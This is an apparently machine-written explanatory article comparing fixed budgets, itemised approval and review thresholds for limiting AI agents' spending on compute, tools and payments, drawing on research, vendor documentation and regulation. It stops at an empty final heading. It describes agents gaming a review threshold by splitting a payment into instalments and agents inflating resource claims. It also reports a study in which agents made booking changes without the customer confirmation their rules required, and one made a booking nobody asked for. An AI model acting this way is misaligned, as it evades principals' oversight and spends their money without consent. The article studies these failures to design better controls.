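# Fixed budgets and itemised approval for AI agents' compute, tools and spending

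## What AI agents spend and how their spending is limited

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task over many steps, calling tools, running code or making payments. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who pays for what it uses. An agent may work for hours while its principal is elsewhere, so the principal has to arrange beforehand what it may use. The principal can grant an amount and leave the agent to spend it, decide each request as it comes in, or put small purchases on an account and have large ones sent to a person for approval.

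All of these give an agent authority, which is different from giving it the means. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an agent's ability to spend money does not give it the authority to do so for every goal. The question is less pressing with ordinary software, because a developer wrote the steps in advance and could estimate their cost. An agent decides its steps, and therefore its expenses, as it goes.

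### Tokens, tool calls and payments

An agent uses compute, tool calls and money paid to other people. Compute is mostly measured in tokens, the units of text that providers use to meter and bill language models. Each time the model picks a tool, it first rereads everything that has happened so far, including the output of earlier tools. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software-repair problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code and about 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning task. Most of the cost came from text going into the model rather than text coming out.

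Re-reading explains a good part of this. If the text starts at *c* tokens and each call adds *d* more, then over *n* calls the model reads *nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, and the second term grows with the square of the number of calls. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* that in Microsoft's office products the median text grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth call. If it grew evenly, by 2,000 tokens a call, the model would read about 1.17 million tokens over the thirty calls. Caching saves the provider from recomputing most of the repeated text, which makes that text cheaper but not free.

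Compute also includes processor time. Anthropic's *Session budgets*, which documents a spending cap for agents that run on the company's servers, lists a charge of $0.08 an hour for running time, in addition to the charge for tokens.

Tool calls are easy to count and cap, but their number is only a rough guide to cost. The model normally rereads the text after each call, and *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that runs with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much as runs with a text of similar size and fewer calls. An agent that issues several calls together in one turn needs only one rereading. The calls themselves also vary greatly. According to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), a tool call can be a quick look at a file, a resource-intensive command, a web retrieval or the whole work of a sub-agent, a second agent to which the first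 hands part of the task. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, calls of more than a minute made up 4.9% of the tool calls in sessions with Anthropic's Claude models and 92% of the time spent on tools. A limit of 100 tool calls could therefore allow a few seconds of work or several hours.

An agent's payments to others range from one cent for a web search, at Anthropic's list price, to the price of a data licence or a plane ticket. Foster observes that an agent calling paid services can exceed its budget before anyone sees the cost. Payments are also the hardest item to reverse. Fireblocks, whose digital-currency vaults can fund agents, warns that the blockchain transfers an agent authorises are irreversible.

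A single instruction can set off many of these steps. In Microsoft's Deep Research, an agent that answers questions through a long loop of model calls and searches, Arya and colleagues counted an average of 9.38 model calls per user request, and the application itself started 89% of all calls. Sessions averaged between two and three user requests. The median session had 13 calls and the 99th percentile had 160, so hundreds of steps are the exception in that product. Other designs allow for many more. In *Agent Swarm*, Moonshot AI advertises up to 300 sub-agents and more than 4,000 tool calls for one task, though this is the vendor's own figure for the upper end. According to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, the data security company Forcepoint warns that one simple request can trigger tens or hundreds of operations, and that a badly configured automation can cause this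 without any attacker.

### Budgets, claims and thresholds

Suppose an agent assembling a dataset needs thirty items at $5 each and one licence at $120, for a total of $270.

A *fixed budget* is an amount of money, compute or tool calls that the principal grants in advance and the agent can use without further approval. Here the principal grants $300, which leaves $30 to spare, and doesn't need to hear from the agent again until the dataset is ready or the money runs out.

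An *itemised claim* is a request for one action or purchase that states the amount and the purpose. The principal approves or rejects it before the agent goes ahead. Under itemised approval, the agent has no money of its own to spend. It files 31 claims, 30 of them for $5.

The combined design has a *review threshold*. The agent pays for smaller requests from its budget and needs approval for larger ones. With a threshold of $50 and an account of $180, the agent buys the thirty items without asking and files a single claim, for the $120 licence. If the principal approves the claim, the agent gets the $120 in addition to the $180.

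| Design | Granted in advance | Claims filed | Spending that the principal decides item by item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | $300 | 0 | $0 |
| Itemised approval | $0 | 31 | $270 |
| Combined | $180 | 1 | $120 |

The fixed budget and the combined design both expose the principal to the same $300, but in the combined design the agent can't spend $120 of it until someone approves the licence. One claim out of a possible 31 covers 44% of the planned spending, but only because the example includes one large purchase. A dataset of fifty-four items at $5 would cost the same $270 and never trigger a review.

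A *per-item cap* limits the size of any single action or payment, whatever the total. A request over the cap fails, whereas a review threshold, which also applies to a single purchase, sends larger requests to a reviewer. A cap of $50 would prevent the agent from buying the licence.

The word "claim" comes from human expenses, where the employee usually pays first. Someone who buys a train ticket for work hands in the receipt to get the money back, and until then carries the risk that the employer will refuse. An agent has no money of its own to advance, so if the principal refused a claim after the agent had paid, the principal would still bear the loss. The decision therefore has to come before the payment. This difference matters when applying evidence from human organisations to agents, because a late decision stops an agent's work but only annoys an employee waiting for a travel refund.

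Any of these amounts can be a hard limit or an advisory one. Software outside the model enforces a *hard limit* by refusing any request that goes over it. An *advisory limit* is one that the principal asks the model to respect, but nothing enforces it. Warnings to the principal are not hard limits either. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes spend alerts, which notify a customer but let traffic continue, from a hard spend limit, after which requests fail.

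### Where a limit can sit

The simplest way for a principal to set a limit is to write it into the model's instructions, such as "spend no more than $300". Some providers offer a more elaborate version. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a beta feature, shows the model a running countdown of the tokens it has left for the task, which it can use to pace its work and finish in an orderly way. The company calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it when stopping midway would do more harm than finishing. If the budget is plainly too small for the work, the model may decline the task or reduce its scope. The countdown also doesn't match the bill, because it counts each piece of text once, however often the model re-reads it. In the thirty-call case above, it would fall by roughly 60,000 tokens while the model read more than a million.

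The program that runs the agent, which starts each model call and carries out each tool call, can also enforce a limit. Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for one such program, describes limits on money, tokens and working time. The program checks these limits between turns and ends the run if the agent has exceeded one. Sub-agents share the budget of the agent that started them because, according to Docker, an agent could otherwise multiply its budget by creating more of them.

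Outside the program that runs the agent, there may also be a gateway, a server that passes requests from the agent to the model provider. In an example from LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, the gateway refuses an agent's requests with an error message once the agent has made 25 model calls or spent $5 in a session, whichever comes first. The gateway keeps its own count, so the limit can still work if the program that runs the agent has a fault. Each request must carry a label identifying its session for the gateway to count it correctly, and the principal can set the gateway to reject requests without one.

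The outermost place to enforce a spending limit is with the party that supplies the service or moves the money, which for compute is the model provider. Anthropic's session budget, unlike its task budget, is a hard limit in dollars. The company adds up tokens, web searches and running time at list prices, and stops sending new requests to the model once the total reaches the cap. A request already under way still finishes, so a session with a cap of 50 cents can end at 53. The session then pauses, and the principal can raise the cap to let it continue. Some systems avoid overshooting the cap by reserving the largest possible cost of a call before it runs.

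The outermost limit on an agent's purchases is set at the card or the wallet. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes payment cards with a maximum per transaction, a monthly maximum and a list of permitted kinds of merchant, so that a travel-booking agent's card, for example, works at airlines and hotels but not in shops. The company that issues the card to its agent can also approve or decline each purchase before the charge goes through. By default it has two seconds to respond, after which the card's standing rules apply. Few people could judge a purchase in that time, so in practice a program handles this form of itemised approval, and it may decline the purchase and pass it to a human reviewer.

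Fireblocks limits spending at the wallet, and according to its documentation, its payment agent enforces no spending limit of its own. The agent cannot spend more than the balance of its vault. Fireblocks' rules also cap spending per transaction and per hour or day, and require a person to approve payments above a threshold on their phone. This commercial product combines fixed budgets with itemised approval, and the company likens it to the controls that firms already have over human purchasing. Circle's agent wallets hold USDC, its dollar-backed digital currency, and have a limit of 100 USDC per month if the owner sets none.

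No single system tracks everything an agent uses. A gateway records the cost of model calls and a card issuer records purchases, but neither has the other's records. The $300 in the dataset example covers only items and a licence. To get one figure for the whole task, the principal has to set a separate limit on compute, say $5 at the gateway, and add it to the $300.

### Overspending, gaming and unnoticed misuse

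The designs can be judged against three failures. One is overspending, in which the agent uses more than the principal meant to grant. This can happen without any fault in the model. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, found at dinner that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost him $1,000, according to Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner*. His account bought new tokens $1,000 at a time without asking him again. In effect, he had given a standing permission, a single approval that covers all later actions of the same kind. Many of his employees, by contrast, run into limits and have to ask for more.

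An agent games a limit when it keeps to the letter of the limit but defeats its purpose. If the seller allowed payment in parts, the dataset agent could pay for the $120 licence in three instalments of $40, each under the $50 threshold, without anyone reviewing the purchase. The agent would still be within its account balance, with $60 left for the thirty items, enough for twelve of them. But the principal would have lost the chance to approve or refuse the purchase, which the threshold was meant to provide.

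An agent can pay for the wrong thing without exceeding any limit, and the misuse can go unnoticed. Six duplicate items would cost $30. The $300 budget and the $180 account each have exactly $30 to spare, so neither would stop the agent from buying them. Under itemised approval, a reviewer would have six chances to catch the duplicates, but might miss them if approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up, had already set in.

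Supporters of a fixed budget argue that a hard ceiling limits the loss to an amount the principal chose, without requiring anyone's further attention. Supporters of itemised approval reply that a ceiling doesn't control what the money buys, and that only a decision before each payment can stop a bad one. The combined design assumes that a reviewer's attention is also limited, and that the principal should save it for the few requests large enough to be worth reading.

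## The case for a fixed budget

A principal who sets a hard limit of $300 knows before the agent starts that the loss can't exceed $300, even if the agent misunderstands the task, repeats a step endlessly or follows instructions that an attacker planted on a web page. The principal only has to decide how much they can bear to lose, without estimating how likely each failure is. This depends on the limit working, and some limits overshoot slightly. One session with a 50-cent limit, for example, ended at 53 cents.

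*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a system that had no fixed budget. Two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out when it received a $47,000 bill. The story comes from a trade website, so the figures may not be accurate. If the spending was even, the loop cost about $4,270 a day, and a $500 budget would have ended it within three hours without anyone watching.

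Itemised approval protects the principal less as requests multiply, because more bad claims get past the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches nine out of ten bad $5 claims. A thousand bad claims would cost the principal $500, and ten thousand would cost $5,000, even if the reviewer never tired. A fixed budget of $300 would limit the loss to $300 in both cases.

With a fixed budget of $300, the agent can also keep working when nobody is there, including overnight. Under itemised approval, assembling the dataset takes 31 decisions. If the principal needs ten minutes to get to each one, the agent waits for more than five hours in total, and a request filed in the evening may wait until morning.

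The ceiling applies to one grant to one agent. Twenty agents with $300 each can lose $6,000, and a $300 budget that renews every month allows $3,600 a year. An account that refills whenever it runs out, like the one behind Jenkins's $1,000 weekend, has no ceiling.

### How a quota discourages exaggeration

A fixed amount also makes the agent choose between uses. Suppose an agent has ten tasks, each equally likely to need $10 or $2 of compute, so the expected total is $60. The agent can tell which tasks need $10, but the principal can't. If the principal pays every claim, an agent that wants more compute will claim $10 for each task and get $100. Because the claims are all the same, the principal also learns nothing about which tasks need $10.

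Both premises are plausible for AI agents. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that a sub-agent has read material its supervisor hasn't, and that checking its work takes effort. An agent may also have reason to seek more resources. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, argue that payment per token rewards an agent for long answers and for overthinking simple problems. Even without that reward, more compute may improve the agent's chance of finishing the task, and somebody else pays for it.

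Now suppose the principal allows exactly five claims of $10 and five of $2. This quota costs $60 whatever the agent reports. The agent can still lie about which tasks are hard, but each $10 claim it uses on an easy task leaves one fewer for the hard tasks. Say the extra $8 improves the result by eight points on a hard task and by one point on an easy task. Moving a $10 grant from a hard task to an easy one would then lose the agent seven points, so it does best to claim the $10 grants for the hard tasks.

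Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved a general version of this result in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. In one of their examples, two people vote on a long series of issues, and each may claim to care strongly about only half of them. A voter who exaggerates on a minor issue therefore has less influence on a major one. The theorem covers many copies of the same decision and requires each person's reports to match the known frequency of each preference. Being as truthful as the quota allows is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating if the others don't. As the number of copies grows, the outcomes approach those a fully informed principal would have chosen, without any payments to reward honesty. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound in the paper's definition of truthfulness in a *Comment*, and the theorem still holds with a looser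 bound.

With only ten tasks, the quota often fits badly, because the chance that exactly five are hard is about 25%. If seven are hard, two of them get $2 instead of $10, and if three are hard, two easy tasks get $8 more than they need. The fit improves with more tasks because chance differences partly cancel out. Jackson and Sonnenschein estimate that the share of reports the quota forces to be false is on the order of 1/√*K* for *K* decisions. The averages below are for tasks that are equally likely to be hard or easy.

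| Tasks | Cost if every claim is $10 | Cost under the quota | Tasks with the wrong grant, on average | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $60 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 100 | $1,000 | $600 | 4.0 | 4% |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | 12.6 | 1.3% |

### What the quota argument assumes

The $60 ceiling holds whatever the agent wants. The claim that the agent will divide the $60 well needs more assumptions, starting with how the agent values the money. If *u*(*m*, *t*) is the agent's value from having *m* dollars for a task of type *t*, honest reporting requires

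*u*(10, hard) + *u*(2, easy) ≥ *u*(10, easy) + *u*(2, hard).

In other words, the extra $8 must be worth at least as much to the agent on a hard task as on an easy one. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) shows that the general form of this condition, cyclical monotonicity, is exactly what is required for quotas to work over many decisions. An agent that diverts compute for its own purposes would violate it. An easy task with a $10 grant leaves $8 to divert, while a hard task uses the whole grant, so the agent would claim the large grants for the easy tasks.

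The principal must also know roughly how many tasks are hard. If 70% are hard and the quota allows for 50%, a fifth of the tasks will get too little, and adding more tasks won't reduce that share. Ball and Kattwinkel give the example of a doctor who must keep to a quota when prescribing one of three medicines. With 200 patients and a correct quota, at most 10% on average get the wrong medicine. With many patients and a quota that underestimates the need for one medicine by one percentage point, fewer than 2% do. The share can exceed one percentage point because one false label can force another, which they call a "cascade of lies". With grants of $10, $6 and $2, for example, an agent with one hard task too many might label it medium and then have to label a medium task easy, so both tasks get the wrong grant.

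The tasks must also be independent. If all ten belong to one project that turns out either hard or easy as a whole, the quota always gives five of them the wrong grant. Nor can the value of one task depend on whether the others succeed. If ten pieces of code are useless unless all of them work, one underfunded piece can make all ten useless.

The theorem is easiest to apply when the agent sees all the tasks before dividing the money, but agents often get them one at a time. Jackson and Sonnenschein extend the result to decisions made over time, as long as participants care almost as much about later decisions as about earlier ones. An agent that has used its five large grants by the seventh task can't claim another for the last three, so before each claim it has to consider whether a task it hasn't seen yet might need the grant more.

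Most agent budgets fix only the total, which is looser than a quota. An agent with $60 could spend $6 on every task and underfund all the hard ones. Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, asks which rule serves a principal best against the worst agent the principal might have, and finds that a fixed total is best for one kind of bias. Suppose the principal would ideally spend *θᵢ* on task *i* and the agent would spend *θᵢ* + *b*, with the same unknown *b* for every task. Suppose also that each of them counts the loss as the square of the distance from the ideal. An agent that must spend a total of *B* on *n* tasks then chooses

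*aᵢ* = *θᵢ* + (*B* − Σ*θⱼ*)/*n*.

The bias *b* has dropped out, so the agent divides the money as the principal would. With a $60 budget and seven hard tasks, the ideal total is $76, and each task gets $1.60 less than its ideal. However, a fixed total works poorly when the agent is biased towards equal spending or towards extremes. Frankel compares this to a teacher who has to keep to a class average and gives everyone a B. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) finds that, more generally, caps come close to the ideal outcome when there are many independent decisions.

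Language models differ in whether they respond to incentives as these theories predict. In the experiments in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model reported its confidence in the same evidence under different payoff rules. It inflated its reports when selection depended on them, and a scoring rule designed to reward honesty reduced the inflation without removing it. Although the experiments tested reports of confidence rather than claims for compute, they support the premise that unchecked claims drift upwards.

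*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two of Meta's smaller Llama models under the same bidding rule, which in theory makes a truthful bid the best choice. One model bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials. The other did so once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Even a well-designed rule therefore doesn't guarantee honesty, so a principal who relies on a quota to produce honest claims should test the particular model first.

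### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts turn a budget into a specification that software can enforce. A contract has seven parts:

- the input the agent receives
- the output it must deliver, with a minimum quality
- the skills it may use, including tools
- the resources it may consume
- the time it may take
- the measurable criteria for success
- the conditions that end the contract

A contract can set several resource limits at once, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 of external cost. The contract ends when the agent reaches any one of them.

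A contract can end in four ways. It is fulfilled if the work meets enough of the success criteria within the limits, and violated if the agent breaches a limit first. It expires if time runs out, and someone outside can terminate it at any point. The software records how the contract ended and releases the resources.

An agent that hands work to sub-agents writes a smaller contract for each, and their budgets together may not exceed its own. Each sub-agent has its own share, unlike in Docker's program, where sub-agents can draw on one shared budget. The parent agent can divide the money equally, by estimated difficulty, or by what each sub-agent requests, with a cap to stop them from asking for too much. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% as a reserve. A parent with $60 might keep $9 and give three sub-agents $17 each. If one of them finishes after spending $11, the remaining $6 goes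 back into a pool for the others.

Ye and Tan tested the contracts in four experiments with two 2025 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and asked for revisions. With a contract, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the standard deviation fell from about 73,000 to 3,200. A few runaway cases evidently accounted for much of the token use without a contract. The agents solved 52.9% of the problems with a contract and 60.0% without one, a difference of five problems that was not statistically significant.

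The saving must come from two differences other than the token limit, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Runs under contract allowed at most three rounds of revision, against six for the others, and showed the agents a running count of what they had used. The token limit can't explain the saving because it was 50,000, and given the average and spread that Ye and Tan report, no run under contract can have reached it.

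In another experiment, three agents researched 50 topics in sequence. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule on sub-budgets, but this refers to the amounts allocated, not the amounts used. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it, because the software can count a call's tokens only after the call finishes. The quality of the reports varied much less under contract, though a single disastrous run without a contract accounts for most of the difference.

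A smaller test on 24 crisis-communication scenarios compared agents with and without quality thresholds and iteration limits. Those with limits used 23% fewer tokens and produced work of similar quality. One agent without limits kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, so a limit can sometimes help an agent finish a task as well as save money. The remaining experiment varied the time and reasoning allowed for logic puzzles, which is relevant to the risk of setting limits too low.

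### Other harm, wrong purchases and budgets that are too small

A spending cap doesn't limit other kinds of harm. An agent with $5 left can delete a database or send customer records to a stranger, and either action may cost less than a cent. Defenders of budgets reply that an agent needs other limits too. Ye and Tan's contracts also list the permitted skills, so an agent with a contract for data analysis can't use payment software even if it has the technical means. They also point out that approving each purchase wouldn't prevent the deletion either, since it involves no purchase. But a principal who reviews every consequential action, paid or not, could stop it.

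A budget also doesn't control what the money buys. Scarcity offers some protection, because an agent that wastes money has less left for the task. But this only helps if the agent needs the money, and in the dataset example the spare $30 would have paid for all six duplicates. A principal can also divide the budget by category, with $150 for items and $120 for the licence. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocations in a Multidimensional World*, studies a person who wants to restrain their own impulsive spending, and finds that caps on particular goods can be worthwhile even though they are inefficient. The caps would be inefficient here if the licence turned out to cost $90 and the items $6 each. The total would still be $270, but the agent could buy only 25 of the thirty items.

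Success criteria also let the principal check whether spending served its purpose. Under an Agent Contract, duplicates could make the dataset fail a test for unique entries. The principal would then know that something had gone wrong, but only after the agent had spent the money.

A budget that is too small stops agents before they finish useful work. In Ye and Tan's logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70% and ran out of time on 26% of their attempts. With 90 seconds and a medium amount of reasoning, they solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%. Because the second setting also allowed more reasoning, the longer deadline may not account for the whole improvement.

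Defenders of fixed budgets answer with reserves and pooling, which work better as the number of tasks grows. In the ten-task example, $60 falls short of the true need 38% of the time. Adding 15% to the budget reduces that to 17%. With a hundred tasks and the same 15% margin, the risk is about 1%. Defenders can also point out that the principal can raise an exhausted budget, so setting it too low causes a delay, whereas money lost by setting it too high may never be recovered. But if the money runs out at midnight and nobody is available to raise the budget, the agent sits idle until morning, as it would with an unanswered claim.

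## The case for approving each request

Supporters of itemised approval accept that an agent may sit idle overnight, because they think a limit on the total controls the wrong thing. Suppose the dataset agent can buy a recording for $5 from the archive that owns it, or for the same price from a site that copied it without permission. Any budget, cap or threshold that allows one purchase also allows the other. But if the copied recording ends up in the dataset, the principal may have to withdraw the whole dataset and anything built on it. Someone has to look at the individual request to see who is being paid, what the purchase is for and whether the principal can undo it.

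On this view, price is a poor guide to which requests deserve a look. If a share *q* of claims is bad, a reviewer catches a share *r* of those, each one missed costs *L*, and reading a claim costs *c*, then reading claims is worthwhile when

*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose reading a claim takes 50 cents' worth of the reviewer's time, and the reviewer catches nine out of ten bad claims. If a bad $5 purchase costs the principal only the $5, reading claims is worthwhile only if more than 11% of them are bad. If the purchase can do $5,000 of damage, that threshold falls to one in 9,000. Real reviewers may catch far fewer bad claims.

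An approval also records that a particular person agreed to a particular payment. sysdesign-wiki's *Per-transaction human approval for agent spend* notes that people can then let an agent shop without first auditing its behaviour, because they see every payment before it happens. Claude Duet, Anthropic's assistant for small businesses, asks the owner to approve each purchase. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*, Anthropic's chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, said that this keeps people in charge of their spending and called it a necessary foundation before agents get real responsibility. Inc. Russia (2026) cites research by Kantar in which more than half of shoppers preferred to make the final decision themselves.

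The record can also count against the person who approved the request. Stripe tells users of Link, its consumer wallet, that they are responsible for everything their agent buys, even if the agent accidentally buys a different product from the one it showed them. An approval may therefore settle the question of responsibility in the payment company's favour.

### What a claim contains

Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the developer documentation for paying through Link, describes a "spend request" that has most of the parts of a sound claim. The agent must state the amount and explain the purchase in at least 100 characters. The customer reads this explanation when deciding whether to approve the request. For a card payment, the agent must also give the seller's name and web page. It can list the items with their quantities and prices, and show tax and shipping separately.

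In a claim for the dataset's licence, the agent might request $120, name the archive, and explain that the licence covers the thirty recordings and allows commercial use. The agent should also say whether the archive gives refunds and whether the principal already has a similar licence. Stripe has no required field for either, so the agent would have to include both in the explanation.

The claim also needs a unique identifier. If the connection fails, the agent may not know whether its request arrived, and sending it again could create two claims for one licence. Stripe lets the agent attach a key unique to the purchase, so a second request with the same key returns the original claim instead of creating another.

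The reviewer then has to decide somewhere the agent can't reach. Link accepts only a face scan, a fingerprint or a passkey (a login credential stored on the user's device). It doesn't accept a password, which an agent could type.

Once the customer approves, Link gives the agent a card number that works for one purchase, and the customer's real card number stays hidden. Hill writes in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Stripe's launch post for the wallet, that the card can be restricted by amount, currency and merchant. If the checkout adds $8 in tax to an approved $120 purchase, the agent has to request approval again for $128. If Link can't raise the amount, the original approval still stands.

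This ties the approval to a sum and a seller, but not to a product. Link describes it as "only an approval of the proposed spend amount". The card would still work if the agent bought the wrong licence from the approved archive for $120.

A request should also expire, because prices and needs change. Stripe gives the customer 30 minutes to respond, though Link's help page says 30 minutes in one place and ten in another. By default, the agent's software stops checking for an answer after ten minutes, so if a customer approves after 15 minutes, the agent may no longer be waiting to make the purchase.

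While it waits, the agent can work on anything that doesn't depend on the purchase, such as cleaning the recordings it already has. After a refusal, Stripe's instructions are to tell the customer and not to retry without creating a new request. If a request expires, the agent should file again only if the customer still wants the item. Unlike a refusal, an expiry may not reflect a decision, since the customer may only have been asleep.

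### When the approval rule is only an instruction

Approval protects the principal only if the agent cannot skip it. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) tested agents in a simulated airline's customer service, where the rules require an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. In 50 tasks, simulated customers answered the first request for confirmation with "just do it and stop asking". With the rule written only in its instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, made unconfirmed changes in 13 of the 50. Anthropic's newer Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 29 of 128 runs. When software withheld the tools for changing bookings until the customer had said yes, neither model made any unconfirmed changes.

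The design guaranteed zero violations with the gate, because Sikaroudi used the same test for "yes" to open it and to count violations. The real finding is that the ordinary agents failed, but only under pressure. With cooperative customers, Claude Haiku 5.5 always waited for a yes.

The violations were also hard to detect afterwards. In the first round with Claude Haiku 5.5, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks in which the agent had acted without approval, because the final booking matched what the customer wanted. A principal who checks only results would miss these violations too. Other cases ended badly. When one customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights, GPT-4.1 took the pushback as permission and made a new booking that nobody had asked for.

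Enforcement had little measurable effect on how many tasks the agents completed. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 105 of 128 runs with the gate and 112 without it, GPT-4.1 passed 22 tasks with it and 20 without, and neither difference was statistically significant. In most of the runs that only the ordinary Haiku agent passed, the gated agent had handed the customer to a human after repeated pushback. Sikaroudi then added instructions for the agent to explain that it needs a clear yes, restate the change and ask again. So as well as being blocked from acting without approval, an agent needs to know what to do when it doesn't get it.

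The gate in this test checked only whether the customer's last message contained a word such as "yes". Sikaroudi admits that it would have accepted "yes, but not that one".

### Signing a purchase or signing an instruction

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, avoids that ambiguity by tying the user's consent to one exact purchase. The agent carries digitally signed authorisations, called mandates, to the other parties. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies that handle the money that the agent may pay for that checkout. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the current version, in which each mandate can be closed, for a final purchase, or open, for an instruction given in advance. Older descriptions use the names Intent, Cart and Payment Mandate, which come from version 0.1 according to FARIGATE, a tool for checking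 AP2 payments.

If the user is present, the merchant first signs the checkout, with its items and price. The agent passes it to what AP2 calls a Trusted Surface, a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. The user sees the checkout there and signs the closed mandates. Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents. If anyone changes the item or the price, the code no longer matches and the merchant must reject the purchase. Nobody can use the payment for another purchase either, because its mandate contains the same code.

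If the user will be away, they instead sign open mandates that contain constraints, such as a seller and a maximum price. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves time for the task. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the payment companies then check that the purchase meets the constraints.

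| | Human Present (Direct) | Human Not Present (Autonomous) |
|---|---|---|
| What the user signs | Closed mandates for one exact checkout | Open mandates with constraints |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent, with its own key |
| What the merchant checks | The signature and the hash | The signatures, the hash and every constraint |
| If the licence costs $125 instead of $120 | The user has to sign again | The purchase goes through if the maximum allows it |

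Supporters of itemised approval count only a closed mandate that the user has personally signed as consent to a purchase. An open mandate for "a licence from this archive, up to $120" would also allow a $115 licence that forbids commercial use. An open mandate works like a small fixed budget for one purchase, and protects users only against mistakes they foresaw when writing the constraints.

AP2 lets an agent reuse an open mandate only if the first attempt was rejected, so an open mandate is narrower than a standing permission. But that rule is addressed to the agent, which the specification treats as a potential attacker, so a cautious payment company would count the uses itself.

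In a dispute, the mandates and the receipts that the merchant and payment companies return serve as evidence of what the user and each party saw. The specification doesn't determine who bears the loss.

### Stripe's wallet, from April to December 2026

Stripe launched Link's wallet for agents on 29 April 2026. Hill, a Stripe product manager, wrote that users had to review every request before the agent received a card. He also announced plans to let users set spending limits and choose when agents could act without further approval.

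The first part remained true for at least seven months. Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) reports that in October the service's page still listed a budget without individual approvals as a future feature. In late November, Link still required biometric approval of every purchase and set a spending limit that users couldn't raise.

By early December, Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* advertised a choice between approving the amount of each purchase and approving a budget to "let your agent handle the rest". The late-November help page doesn't mention that choice, so the budget option was either very new or not yet open to everyone. According to BTC-ECHO's *Stripe setzt beim Bezahlen mit KI-Agenten auf Stablecoins*, Stripe has also begun letting selected American users deposit money in advance for purchases by Instinct, an AI shopping service.

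According to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* (2026), a company using Stripe's service for businesses decides at what point a movement of money needs human approval. Vlad Stan, who runs the children's media platform Kubrio with AI agents and no other employees, plans to let an agent pay contractors but will still approve every payment.

Having to approve every purchase didn't stop people from using the wallet. Inc. Russia reports that daily spending through it grew almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November, and that more than half of the people who bought something through an agent did so again. Stripe hasn't published absolute amounts, and fast growth is easy from a small base. The figures also can't show how many people would have bought more if they had given the agent a budget instead.

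### What official guidance asks for

In its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, released in January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks organisations to decide at which important points in an agent's work a person must give approval, for example before the agent does something that has serious consequences or can't be undone. Fintech News Singapore names payments among the irreversible actions. IMDA also asks for regular audits of whether human oversight remains effective, because people tend to trust automated systems too much. The revised version 1.5, released on 20 May, covers human approval for agents that move into warehouses, delivery networks and public spaces, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*.

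The framework supports part of the case for itemised approval. It selects requests for approval based on their possible effects and whether those effects can be undone, rather than on price. But it places checkpoints only at selected points in the work, so an organisation could follow it without requiring approval for every $5 purchase, unless it regards all payments as irreversible.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. It doesn't require approval of each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Ordinary shopping isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't normally cover an agent that buys things.

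Payment law comes closer to requiring approval of each purchase. Under UK and EU rules, payment providers must apply strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment (Freshfields, 2026). This usually means two proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. A wallet that asks for a fingerprint before each purchase fits these rules fairly well, but an agent that pays overnight does not. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls the requirements "not well suited" to agents that make multiple transactions for a consumer.

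The current fit between itemised approval and payment law may not last, because the rules date from a time when a person made every payment and British authorities are considering changes. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments" (Payment Expert, 2026). The Treasury then held a consultation from 14 July to 6 October that, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting, asked about authentication and liability for payments by AI agents.

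### Delay, interruption and the agent's own account

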